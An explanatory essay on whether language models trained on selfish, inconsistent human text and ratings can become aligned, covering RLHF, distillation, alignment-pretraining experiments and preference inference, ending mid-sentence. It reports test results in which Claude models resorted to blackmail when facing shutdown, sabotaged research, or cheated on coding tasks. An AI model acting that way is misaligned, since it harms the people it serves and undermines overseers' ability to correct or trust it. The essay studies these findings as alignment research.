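# Learning Alignment from an Unaligned Source

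## What it means to learn alignment from an unaligned source

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to continue text. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant that answers questions, writes code and carries out tasks. Alignment is the problem of getting such a system to act reliably for the good of the people it serves, as those people would judge it if they were informed and had thought it over. A model learns most of what it knows about what is good for people from what people write and how they judge its answers. A growing share of the rest comes from other models, which also learned from people.

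A model's source is whatever supplies its examples, labels or judgements. Calling a source unaligned means only that it falls short of the standard above. Even ordinary decent people are unaligned sources in this sense, because they are partly selfish, contradict themselves and are often wrong. The question is whether training on what they supply can produce an aligned system.

### From source to model

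The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes training in stages, starting with data collection. Developers gather text from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful material. In the next stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) at each point in the text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After weeks or months, this produces a base model. It can continue a physics lecture or a scam email, because the text contained both and the training rewarded predicting both.

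That procedure is not designed to produce good behaviour. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word of a web page, which is a different aim from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Developers try to close this gap in the second stage, post-training, and the 2022 method is still a good one to learn from. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote good answers, called demonstrations, to about 13,000 prompts. Some prompts came from users and some from the contractors. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate the demonstrations, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked competing answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer.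 Finally, the researchers had the assistant answer 31,000 prompts and adjusted it towards answers that the reward model scored highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it produced InstructGPT.

People contribute as judges, as paid demonstrators, and as writers who mostly had no idea that they were training anything. A newer kind of post-training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the human judges with a program that checks whether the answer to a maths problem is correct or whether a piece of code runs. But nobody has a program that checks whether advice was given in good faith.

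Pretraining uses far more data than post-training. Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released its training data in full. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the family's post-training at 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of that. Token counts are a poor measure of influence, since post-training comes last and directly targets behaviour. Still, a model has absorbed a great deal of human conduct before anyone shows it how an assistant should act.

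Other models now write much of this material. Between pretraining and post-training, Olmo 3 trains on a "midtraining" mix of 100 billion tokens, more than half of it synthetic, meaning that a model wrote or rewrote it. The reasoning version then trains on about 2.3 million fine-tuning examples. Their answers come largely from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, whereas OpenAI had contractors writing demonstrations in 2022. Some of the checking is automated too. For one large set of programming answers, the developers kept those that passed test cases written by GPT-4.1. Synthetic text is also used in pretraining. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for that model family, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web text.

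A model that writes training data can pass its own faults on to the next model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) lists three such faults: invented facts, inconsistent reasoning and labels that do not match the content.

### Distillation, strict and loose

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another system, the teacher, to copy what the teacher can do. The word covers two procedures, and the difference matters here.

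The looser sense of distillation is older. In the 2006 version, as *KDFP* (2026) recounts, the teacher generated synthetic data and the student trained on it. The strict sense comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), and it requires the student to match the probability the teacher gives to every label. For example, a classifier shown a photograph of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one still many times higher than it gives "carrot". These small probabilities reflect what the teacher has learned about which things resemble each other, which the label "BMW" alone does not contain.

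Hinton and his co-authors tried this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected a single setting that made it answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It must have learned to recognise them from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" on images of other digits.

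For a language model the same idea applies at every position in a text. Let $q$ be the teacher's probabilities for the next token, $p$ the student's, and $x_{<t}$ the text so far. Strict distillation typically minimises

$$\sum_t \sum_v q(v \mid x_{<t}) \log \frac{q(v \mid x_{<t})}{p(v \mid x_{<t})}$$

where $v$ runs over all possible tokens. The sum is zero when the two lists agree and grows as they diverge. Now suppose that only the teacher's text is available. As van Duijn and colleagues explain, $q$ then collapses: the token that the teacher actually produced counts as having probability 1, and every other token as 0. All that remains at each position is $-\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning. This is distillation in the loose sense. Anyone who copies a closed commercial model has to make do with it, as *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language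 Models* (2025) notes, because the student's developers see the text and not the probabilities behind it.

The expression $-\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is also the loss used in pretraining. Pretraining on human text is therefore loose distillation with humanity as the teacher. It can't be stricter because people leave no record of the other words they nearly wrote. Human text is also a worse case than the output of a closed model, because a developer can ask a commercial model the same question a thousand times and count the answers to get a fair estimate of its probabilities, but can't do that with the author of an old forum post. Most long passages occur only once, and the next passage is by someone else. The base model learns a distribution over many writers, both scrupulous and dishonest, rather than copying any one person.

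### Self-interest, incoherence and mistakes

A contractor who is paid a fixed sum for each pair of chatbot answers she rates may act out of self-interest, and late in the day stop reading to the end and choose whichever answer looks longer. She may also show preference incoherence by preferring answer A to answer B, B to C, and C to A, since no single ranking of the three could produce those choices. Even when she reads every word and wants to reward the honest answer, she may make a mistaken judgement and pick the one with an invented citation because it looks respectable.

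These cases call for different remedies. Her mistake has a correct answer by her own standards, and better information would lead her to it. More information wouldn't change the clicking, because she already knows what she is doing. Where her preferences are circular, there may not yet be a fact about what she wants, in which case a better training method would have nothing to recover.

The model learns self-interest from human writing as well as from the raters. Evolution shaped people to look after themselves and their relatives first, and their writing is full of that self-interest. This is one reason to expect a base model to pick up deceit and power-seeking.

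### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose a panel has to judge whether an assistant's answer is honest, and it is. Each rater judges correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. One might misread a date, while another might be tired. This is random error, so adding raters makes the majority more reliable. The majority of a panel of nine is right about 90% of the time, and the majority of a hundred and one almost always. A model trained to predict individual verdicts can provide the same benefit without a vote. It does best by giving "honest" a probability of 0.7, and if it then returns the more likely verdict, that verdict matches the majority's.

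If the answer instead contains a figure the assistant knew was false, stated in assured, fluent prose, seven raters in ten mistake the assured tone for honesty. Each rater is then right 30% of the time, a majority of nine about 10%, and a majority of 101 almost never. This is systematic error, in which most of the source errs in the same direction and pooling the judgements makes the result less accurate.

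Both cases produce the same data, seven verdicts of "honest" out of ten. We can't tell them apart by studying the verdicts more closely or hiring more raters of the same kind. Someone has to check the figure another way, so that at least a few labels are known to be correct.

Real raters disagree. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment with this kind of training, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time on which of four texts was best, where random guessing would give 25%. OpenAI's contractors in 2022 agreed on about 73% of their comparisons. These figures show that there is noise to remove, but they don't measure how often raters agree on a mistake. The 2019 paper acknowledges that because its models were trained on ratings from one pool of people, a good score from the same pool shows only that training has fitted those people's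 ratings, which may not capture what the researchers care about. It adds that such training gives models an incentive to exploit quirks in the labelling process.

Pretraining text also contains shared errors. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) uses astrology as an example. A model that predicts the typical answer sounds like a hydrologist when asked about water, because the people who write most about water tend to know about it. Astrology is different because those who write most about star signs tend to believe in them. When Cunningham asked GPT-4 for the characteristics of Virgos, it listed them.

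### What it would mean to exceed the source

A model can surpass its source in three ways. It can be more capable, solving problems that the people behind its data could not, or solving them more often. Formal standards for this range from beating the average person to beating the best person on each question. It can be more consistent, giving the same verdict on the same case where people waver. It can also have better values, caring more steadily about the people it serves than they do about each other. Showing that a model has one of these advantages does not show that it has the others, though people often treat it as if it did.

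InstructGPT is the clearest evidence that a model can behave better without being more capable. Raters preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, the InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The same training lowered scores on several standard tests of reading and translation until the researchers mixed some pretraining back in. It also produced no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

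These results support a weaker claim than "better values", though. Most of the evidence is contractors' preferences. Contractors who had supplied no training data liked the answers about as well as those who had, which rules out a narrow fit to particular individuals, but the two groups could share blind spots. Ouyang and colleagues claim only to have aligned the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", which may differ from what those people would want if they were informed and had reflected.

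Consistency is the easiest of the three to obtain and guarantees the least. In the example of the false figure in assured prose, a model that has learned the majority's verdict will call the answer honest every time. It is more consistent than any rater on the panel, but it is always wrong on answers of this kind, while a single rater was wrong seven times in ten. Greater capability may make the problem worse, because a more capable assistant that has learned that raters reward an assured tone will produce that tone more skilfully. Conversely, an assistant could be more scrupulous than all forty contractors and still be worse at arithmetic than any of them.

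### The dispute

Some argue that a copy cannot be better than what it copies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) claims without qualification that in self-distillation, where a model learns from its own earlier versions or from larger members of its family, the student cannot surpass the teacher and gains no genuinely new knowledge. Applied to values, this would mean that if nobody in the data is aligned, the model has no aligned conduct to imitate. Others argue that training selects and combines as well as copies. Cunningham points out that the average of many people's answers has a smaller error than their answers have on average, and that a model can draw on a hydrologist for one question and an entomologist for the next. On this view, people are at their best in different places and at different times, and training might collect their good conduct and leave out the rest.

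## Self-interest in human text, and the proposal to write better examples

The hope that training could collect people's good conduct and leave out the rest depends on there being enough good conduct to collect. One argument from evolutionary psychology is that there isn't. On this view, filtering out lies and scams would not be enough, because none of the people who wrote the text were aligned with anyone else.

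### The argument from evolution

The argument begins with the self-interest that evolution left in people. They still cooperate very well because they are good at finding arrangements that benefit both sides. But each side expects a return, and the arrangement usually ends when the return stops. In the argument's terms, people are allied with one another but not aligned. An employee and her manager each act as if they had the other's interests at heart, until she gets a better offer or he has to cut staff. Parents come closer to alignment, but a mother's care for one child competes with the chance of having another. A grandmother's love comes closest among humans, because after menopause she can no longer have more children of her own.

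To predict what such people write, a base model has to learn to produce flattery, laziness, feigned loyalty, deceit and power-seeking. These behaviors do limited damage among people because people need each other. An AI that was better than people at everything would need nothing from them, so there would be no basis for an alliance. Historically, many monarchs and autocrats had roughly ordinary ethics and power that nobody could check, and their subjects often suffered for it. An AI with the morals of an average person and far more power would therefore not be good enough.

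Autocrats are weaker historical evidence than they seem, because people who fight their way to absolute power aren't average. Hereditary monarchs are a fairer test because they inherited their power, and many of them were terrible, though a childhood at court isn't ordinary either.

### Portraying a motive and having one

The argument is weakest where it moves from predicting selfish writers to being selfish. To continue a swindler's email, a model has to represent what the swindler wants and how swindlers write, but it doesn't follow that the model wants the money. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, points out that a system can know what a concept such as honesty means without being motivated by it. For the same reason, a model that has read all of moral philosophy may not be motivated by it either.

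A model has the ability to deceive if it can write convincing deceit when the context calls for it, while its disposition is what it does by default in the role people give it. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) calls a base model a "mixture of personas", any of which a suitable prompt can bring out. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) makes disposition measurable by defining an "alignment prior", the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when a prompt gives it a particular persona. Tice and colleagues estimate this prior by telling the model that it is an AI assistant, giving it chances to misbehave and counting how often it takes them.

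Whether a real motive lies behind the persona matters less than it seems to, because a model that is only playing a schemer can do the same damage as a real one if it has the passwords to a company's servers.

Post-training is supposed to pick one character out of the mixture and make it the default, but it does this unevenly. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model with access to a company's email finds out that the company is about to shut it down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of its examples were conversations, whereas in the test the model was acting on its own with tools. They think that in situations the examples didn't cover, the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect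 of an AI in such a story. In a related test, where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, because post-training had attached the good conduct mainly to one character and left the others available.

This evidence supports part of the evolutionary argument but points to a different fault in the source. Kutasov and colleagues think the model's bad expectations came mostly from science fiction about AIs, which is a narrower problem than human selfishness and easier to fix.

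The unevenness may also reflect narrow safety training more than the limits of post-training. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, trained models at OpenAI on realistic scenarios that target beneficial traits. They report gains on dozens of tests of aligned behaviour, including in fields the training had not covered.

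### How much human care there is to learn

The argument also confuses why a trait evolved with what a person with that trait wants. Parental love may exist because it spread genes, but a father at his child's hospital bed wants the child to get well and isn't thinking about genes. Contraception shows how much people's wants can differ from the evolutionary function that produced them. People also adopt unrelated children and give blood to strangers they will never meet. A sceptic can give an evolutionary explanation for each case, perhaps concern for reputation or a misfired family instinct. But people acting on a misfired instinct to care still care about others, and the text they write reflects that care.

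Text is also not a fair sample of how people behave. Advice columns, eulogies and codes of medical ethics describe better behaviour than their writers manage, but people also write far more about betrayal than about ordinary honest behaviour. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

A more modest claim still holds. Human care is real, but it is strong towards a few people, weak towards strangers, and liable to fade when it requires a large sacrifice. Those limits are tolerable in a neighbour but would be a serious fault in a system that serves millions of strangers, so the worry about power remains even if people care a good deal more than the argument allows.

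### How human a safe AI needs to be

Carlsmith was writing about the opposite fear, that AIs will turn out too alien. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training gives AIs a mix of strange drives that happen to score well during training but will lead to catastrophe once the AI is powerful enough. Carlsmith agrees that if an AI pushes extremely hard towards a long-term vision of the future, small flaws in that vision are fatal, and that current methods can't get it exactly right. But he doesn't think anyone should build that kind of AI. He wants AIs that follow instructions and turn down chances to go rogue, for example by resisting shutdown or seizing control. He thinks this goal leaves much more room for error.

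His reply also works for an AI that is too human. He distinguishes two parts of an AI's motivation. Ambition is how much it wants the power that going rogue would bring, and inhibition is how averse it is to the ways of getting that power. The evolutionary argument concerns only ambition. An accountant may badly want to be rich and still be safe with the company cheque book, because she would never forge a signature. Likewise, a model could carry over a fair amount of human self-interest and still be safe, provided its refusals held in every dangerous situation it actually met.

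Carlsmith acknowledges that much depends on that proviso. An AI with any long-term aims may look for a way to pursue them that its scruples don't quite rule out. The less human its motives are, the harder it is for people to predict where those scruples will fail. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives to restrain AIs smarter than people, and would want to move quickly to something better.

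He also sees an advantage in human text that the evolutionary argument omits. Natural selection could not make people care directly about genetic fitness, because until recently nobody had the concept. A language model has the concepts of honesty and harm before post-training begins, so its motives are more likely to form around them. The text that contains the bad examples also gives developers the terms to describe good ones. When he wrote, the misconduct that researchers had caught in AI systems mostly served goals that people recognise, such as finishing the task or staying in operation, so it looks more like something learned from us than the product of an alien mind.

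### Two kinds of character

The remedy proposed alongside the evolutionary argument is to write the examples that human text lacks. Developers would produce documents in which AIs act for people's good, including some in which the AI gives up its own existence to do so, and add them to pretraining. The suggested scale is around a trillion tokens, which is feasible because it is about a sixth of Olmo 3's pretraining text and far less than the synthetic text used to train Arcee's Trinity models.

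The humans in these documents would still be self-interested. If everyone in the corpus were selfless, a model would not learn what people want, why they bargain or when they are lying, and so could not look after them well. It might even reject real people when it discovered what they are like. The corpus therefore needs humans with wants of their own and AIs who want only what is good for those humans. Ordinary books and web pages can stay in, with added commentary in which an AI points out where somebody is acting selfishly and what is likely to come of it. Post-training would then mainly have to convince the model that it is an AI, which is true, and that it should act like the AIs it has read about.

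Aydin and colleagues propose something similar, but would rewrite the whole corpus as the experience of a single narrator. *Moby-Dick* would open with a remark that "I" am reading it today, and an encyclopedia entry on forestry would become a lesson from a kind grandfather. They expect that a model that learned every fact through a narrator with settled values would have difficulty using those facts against those values. They report no experiments. The two-character version doesn't rely on this effect. Its model can still write a selfish human, so safety depends on the model never treating that character as itself. The test in which Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse under another name shows how that might happen.

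### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice and colleagues tested a small version of the idea. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, and varied only the text about AI. For one model, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI and of hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, about 9% of the pretraining data. For two others, they used language models to write millions of documents, such as news articles, lectures and plot summaries, in which an AI in a high-stakes situation chooses either the aligned or the misaligned action. These documents made up about 1% of the training text.

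The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. The researchers had generated the synthetic documents from 2,671 of these scenarios and held back the rest. They also tried adding the documents only in the last billion tokens of training, half of which were synthetic. The table shows how often base models chose the misaligned action, before any post-training.

| Text about AI | Scenarios with matching documents | Held-back scenarios |
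|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% |
| Misaligned AIs added at the end | 74% | 68% |
| Aligned AIs added at the end | 1% | 1% |

A model that guesses at random between two options scores 50%, so the 45% for ordinary text shows that the model had hardly any preference and did not lean towards treachery. This is evidence against the strong form of the evolutionary argument, according to which human text should have given the model a definite pull in the wrong direction. The added documents could create a preference in either direction. Adding good examples also worked much better than removing bad ones.

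All the models then went through the same post-training, with about two million conversations and a round of preference training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given text about aligned AIs throughout its earlier training. Oddly, the model given text about misaligned AIs throughout also chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary one. The added text lowered average scores across seven benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points, though in the worst case the score on one test of physical common sense fell from 66% to 55%.

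These figures probably overstate the effect on conduct. The synthetic documents closely resemble the test scenarios, even the held-back ones, which cover similar themes in the same format. The models may have partly learned how to answer that type of question. Tice and colleagues also tried gentler material, such as public-domain novels (including *Huckleberry Finn*) rewritten to include a loyal AI companion, and it had a much smaller effect. Their method also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts misbehaving generally.

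An earlier experiment changed text about harm in general. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, gave them safety training and then further training on school mathematics, and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. They included the mathematics because even harmless further training tends to weaken safety training. A model that had learned from raw web text complied 38.8% of the time. One trained on only the safest text complied 43.8% of the time, perhaps because it had never seen anything harmful and had not learned how to respond to it. The researchers then added rewritten versions of harmful pages, which lowered compliance to 33.6%. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a mother explains it to her child. Adding dialogues that refuse harmful requests lowered compliance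 to 25.1%, and adding essays explaining why such requests are wrong lowered it to 20.0%. Finally, they tagged harmful passages in the training text so that the model could steer away from the tag when writing, which lowered compliance to 8.4%. Scores on standard benchmarks held up.

Complying with a harmful request is different from pursuing harmful ends of one's own, so this experiment bears only indirectly on self-interest. But it supports the decision to keep flawed humans in the corpus. In both experiments, the models did best when they were trained on text that showed bad conduct together with a good response to it.

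### Whether the effect lasts

In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI repeated the experiment on a much stronger model, similar to the company's o4-mini. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes three runs. One model was trained on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AIs, another on as many about misaligned AIs, and a third on neither. All three were then trained to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training. On the original multiple-choice scenarios, the models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps than in the original experiment. On more realistic conversations, including some adapted from real ChatGPT traffic, both kinds of document usually helped about equally. On one benchmark of concern for people's well-being, the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs did better. When the models acted as agents and had chances to cheat on coding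 tasks or break rules in secret, the three were indistinguishable on average.

If stories of bad AIs help as much as stories of good ones, the model can't simply be imitating the characters. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document makes alignment more salient, so the model learns good behaviour faster in later training. That would also explain the odd result in the original experiment. But it would weaken the case for the proposal, which depends on the model imitating the good AI.

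Anthropic got more encouraging results. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories of AIs that live up to it. None of the stories involved blackmail, yet the rate in the blackmail test fell from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. One likely reason for the difference is that this later training rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI had deliberately left out safety training. Another likely reason is that Anthropic's stories explain why the character acts as it does, and many of the documents are explicitly about Claude. Nobody has yet compared the two sets of documents under the same later training, which would help separate these explanations.

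The most severe test so far, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), supports the cautious reading. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages and can either follow a charter that shares the work out fairly or hire the cheapest crew. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 worked examples in which the fair choice and the cheap choice were the same. When the two choices later differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheap crew over the fair one, that rate fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as much as before.

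In another version, every worked example followed the charter, but none involved two of its seven rules. The model had read about those two rules but obeyed them only 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read the charter. The gain is real but far too small, because the proposal needs good conduct in situations that nobody has demonstrated. Nobody can safely stage the most important of these, such as an AI having a real opportunity to seize power. Reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. Some models quoted the charter in their reasoning but still hired the cheap crew.

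The setting is artificial, and most of the results come from a single training run each. Baines and colleagues expect that AI companies have better methods than the published ones they used. Even so, the 2% figure matters for learning from people, because a contractor who rewards a flattering answer one time in fifty may be supplying about that share of conflicting examples. Human self-interest would then return through post-training, however carefully someone had written the pretraining text.

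### Who writes the examples

The remaining objection is that the new text would come from people, or from models trained on human text, with the same flaws as the old text. But they don't have to be selfless to write selfless characters. A coward can write a convincing hero because he is in no danger while writing and can revise the scene until it is right. Someone who writes a story about an AI that accepts being shut down also gives up nothing by writing it. Aydin and colleagues argue similarly that today's assistants misbehave mostly when users set out to provoke them, and that a model rewriting text in a closed system has no such users.

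Anthropic has some direct evidence for this. In three tests of whether a model would blackmail, sabotage or frame someone, Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option about 22% of the time. Kutasov and colleagues had the same model write advice to imaginary users who faced ethical dilemmas, then rewrite it using the relevant part of the constitution. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice brought the model's rate down to about 1%. Without the rewriting step, the rate was 19%. So the model could describe much better conduct than its own, but only when it had a written standard to check its advice against.

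Anthropic also tried about 10,000 transcripts in which the model simply turned the temptation down, but these lowered the rate only to 15%. Examples that explained the ethical reasons for refusing lowered it to about 3%. Whoever writes the examples therefore has to understand why the conduct is good, and someone has to be able to recognise a good example, which can't be taken for granted. When the researchers used the model that scored Claude's answers in ordinary training to choose the transcripts, the rate was higher than 15%, probably because that model was a poor judge of right behaviour in such situations.

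The proposal deals much better with selfishness than with mistakes, because a writer can leave her own greed out of a story but can't leave out an error she doesn't know she is making. If most people mistake a confident manner for a sign of honesty, they will repeatedly write honest AIs as confident. Asking several models to check the text won't help much if they all learned the same mistake from the same people. A model may also pass on traits through text that shows no visible sign of them, so no reader could catch them. Defenders of the proposal reply that the first attempt only has to produce an AI good enough to help correct the next. They also hope that a model will learn the natural idea of caring for people's good, which all the documents share, rather than the writers' particular errors about it. But errors that many writers share are also patterns in the text, and a model would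 predict the text better by learning them too.

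## Whether inconsistent human preferences leave anything to learn

Calling a shared belief an error assumes that there is a right answer. A question about a river's length has one, but it is less clear that a question about what people want does, because people's preferences contradict each other and no outcome can satisfy them all.

### Cycles and frames

Suppose a collector prefers painting A to B, B to C, and C to A, each strongly enough to pay £10 for the swap. She owns C. A dealer offers to swap it for B if she pays £10, then B for A and A for C on the same terms. She accepts each trade because she prefers the painting she is offered, and ends up with the painting she started with and £30 less. Economists call this a money pump. Most people would notice after a round or two and stop trading. That shows they can abandon the cycle, but it doesn't show which of the three preferences they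 would give up.

As with the contractor's circular ratings, no single ranking fits these choices, because it would need $u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)$, where $u$ is the value she puts on each painting. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so it can't represent a cycle either. If raters make the three circular choices equally reliably, the best fit is three equal scores, and the model learns nothing from the ratings about which answer is best. A group can produce a cycle even when each member is consistent. If one rater ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and another C, A, B, then majorities of two to one prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

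People also reverse their preferences when only the wording changes. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 152 students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the certain programme. Another 155 students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths: 400 people would die under the first, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain programme. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently had they read the other version. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty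 and physicians.

Their explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and that each additional life counts for less the further the total is from that point. When the options are described in terms of people saved, the starting point is 600 deaths, so saving 200 people for certain feels better than a one-third chance of saving all 600. When they are described in terms of people dying, the starting point is no deaths, so 400 certain deaths feel worse than a two-thirds chance of 600. An assistant trained on the first group's ratings would learn to recommend caution, while one trained on the second group's would learn to recommend gambling.

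### The argument that there is no target

Two arguments lead from these findings to the conclusion that there is nothing to learn. The first is that people don't have a consistent set of values. The second is that even if they do, nobody could work out what it is from their behaviour.

According to the first argument, aligning an AI with human values requires a stable, finite and consistent body of facts about what people want, which explains their choices and is also good. Psychologists have found nothing like that. People have conflicting desires at the same moment, and their actions are a compromise that shifts with mood and circumstance. In a 1973 experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, theology students on their way to give a talk passed a man who seemed to need help. About 10% of those in a hurry stopped, compared with 63% of those with time to spare. What people say they value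 often differs from what they do and from what moves them, and can change with the order of the questions. On this view, "human values" is a useful description of behaviour, much as a ridge can be described as one mountain with three summits or as three mountains. There are no real values underneath for an AI to find, so its designers would do better to have it carry out specific requests, or to limit what it can do.

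This evidence shows that preferences are inconsistent in places. But the collector whose preferences among three paintings form a cycle still prefers any of them to a broken arm, and the students who hurried past probably didn't think it was good for the man to lie there. People can have a partial ranking, which settles many comparisons and leaves others open. A system that followed only the settled comparisons would avoid killing, defrauding and deceiving people, which is a large part of what anyone wants from alignment.

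The argument that inconsistent preferences leave nothing to learn is stronger for unfamiliar questions, such as how much weight to give people who don't exist yet, or whether it would be good to copy human minds into computers. People may have no preferences about these questions, and a very powerful system might have to act on them anyway. So there is something to learn, but there are gaps, some of them important.

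### One pattern of behaviour, many possible goals

Even someone with perfectly consistent goals may not reveal them through her actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) makes this precise by splitting whatever produces a person's behaviour into two parts. The reward function $R$ represents what she wants by assigning a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every situation. The planner $p$ turns what she wants into what she does, and it includes her skill, biases and forgetfulness. Together they produce her policy $\pi$, a list of what she does in each situation. An explanation of her behaviour is a pair $(p, R)$ for which $p(R) = \pi$.

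A woman takes a heart tablet every night, except when the phone rings at nine. The obvious explanation is that she wants to stay well and forgets when something interrupts her. The table lists this explanation with four others. In the table, $p_g$ is a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. $R_\pi$ gives 1 to whatever she actually does and 0 to everything else, and $p_\pi$ produces her actual behaviour whatever the reward. A minus sign in front of a planner means the planner treats every goal as its opposite.

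| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| $(p, R)$ | To stay well | Sensibly, but interruptions make her forget |
| $(p_g, R_\pi)$ | To do exactly what she does, including skipping the tablet when the phone rings | Perfectly |
| $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$ | To do anything except what she does | As badly as possible, every time |
| $(p_\pi, 0)$ | Nothing | By fixed habit |
| $(-p, -R)$ | To fall ill | By mistaking her goal for its opposite, then acting sensibly, but interruptions make her forget |

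All five explanations predict the same behaviour every night. More observation can't separate them, because the proof assumes that the observer knows the policy $\pi$ perfectly. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answer is more behaviour that all five can explain. In fact, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

The choice between these explanations matters a great deal to an AI meant to help her. On the first, it should remind her after a phone call; on the second, it should leave her alone; and on the last, it should help her fall ill. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on an earlier theorem about regret, which is how far a course of action falls short of the best one available, as measured by a given reward function. Whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits the observations gives it at least half the maximum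 possible regret.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When many theories fit the data, scientists prefer the simplest. By the measure of simplicity Armstrong and Mindermann used, this preference does not favor the first, sensible explanation, although it seems much simpler than the rest. Their measure was Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

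Any explanation that fits contains enough information to produce the policy, because one can run the planner on the reward function. So no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself. But a programmer who has the policy can write the second explanation in a few extra lines: give 1 for the action on the list and 0 for any other, then pick the action with the highest number. For every pair $(p, R)$ that fits,

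$$K(p_g, R_\pi) \le K(\pi) + c_1 \le K(p, R) + c_1 + c_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the lengths of a few lines of code. The perfectly rational explanation is therefore about as simple as any explanation can be, and similar reasoning covers the third and fourth rows. The last row costs only two minus signs more than the first, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's goal from its exact opposite.

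The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify which parts of her behaviour are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. One such mistake is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, changes how much they will pay for something. A full explanation would have to include why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is in each person.

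Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step only as a conjecture. The rest of the argument also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true explanation is written as a single character. The result for opposite goals is harder to avoid, because it requires only a language in which a minus sign takes little code, and it holds however simple the true explanation is.

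### What extra assumptions would help

What the observer needs is a normative assumption, meaning a belief about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply one. A common choice is that people are noisily rational, so that they take better actions more often:

$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

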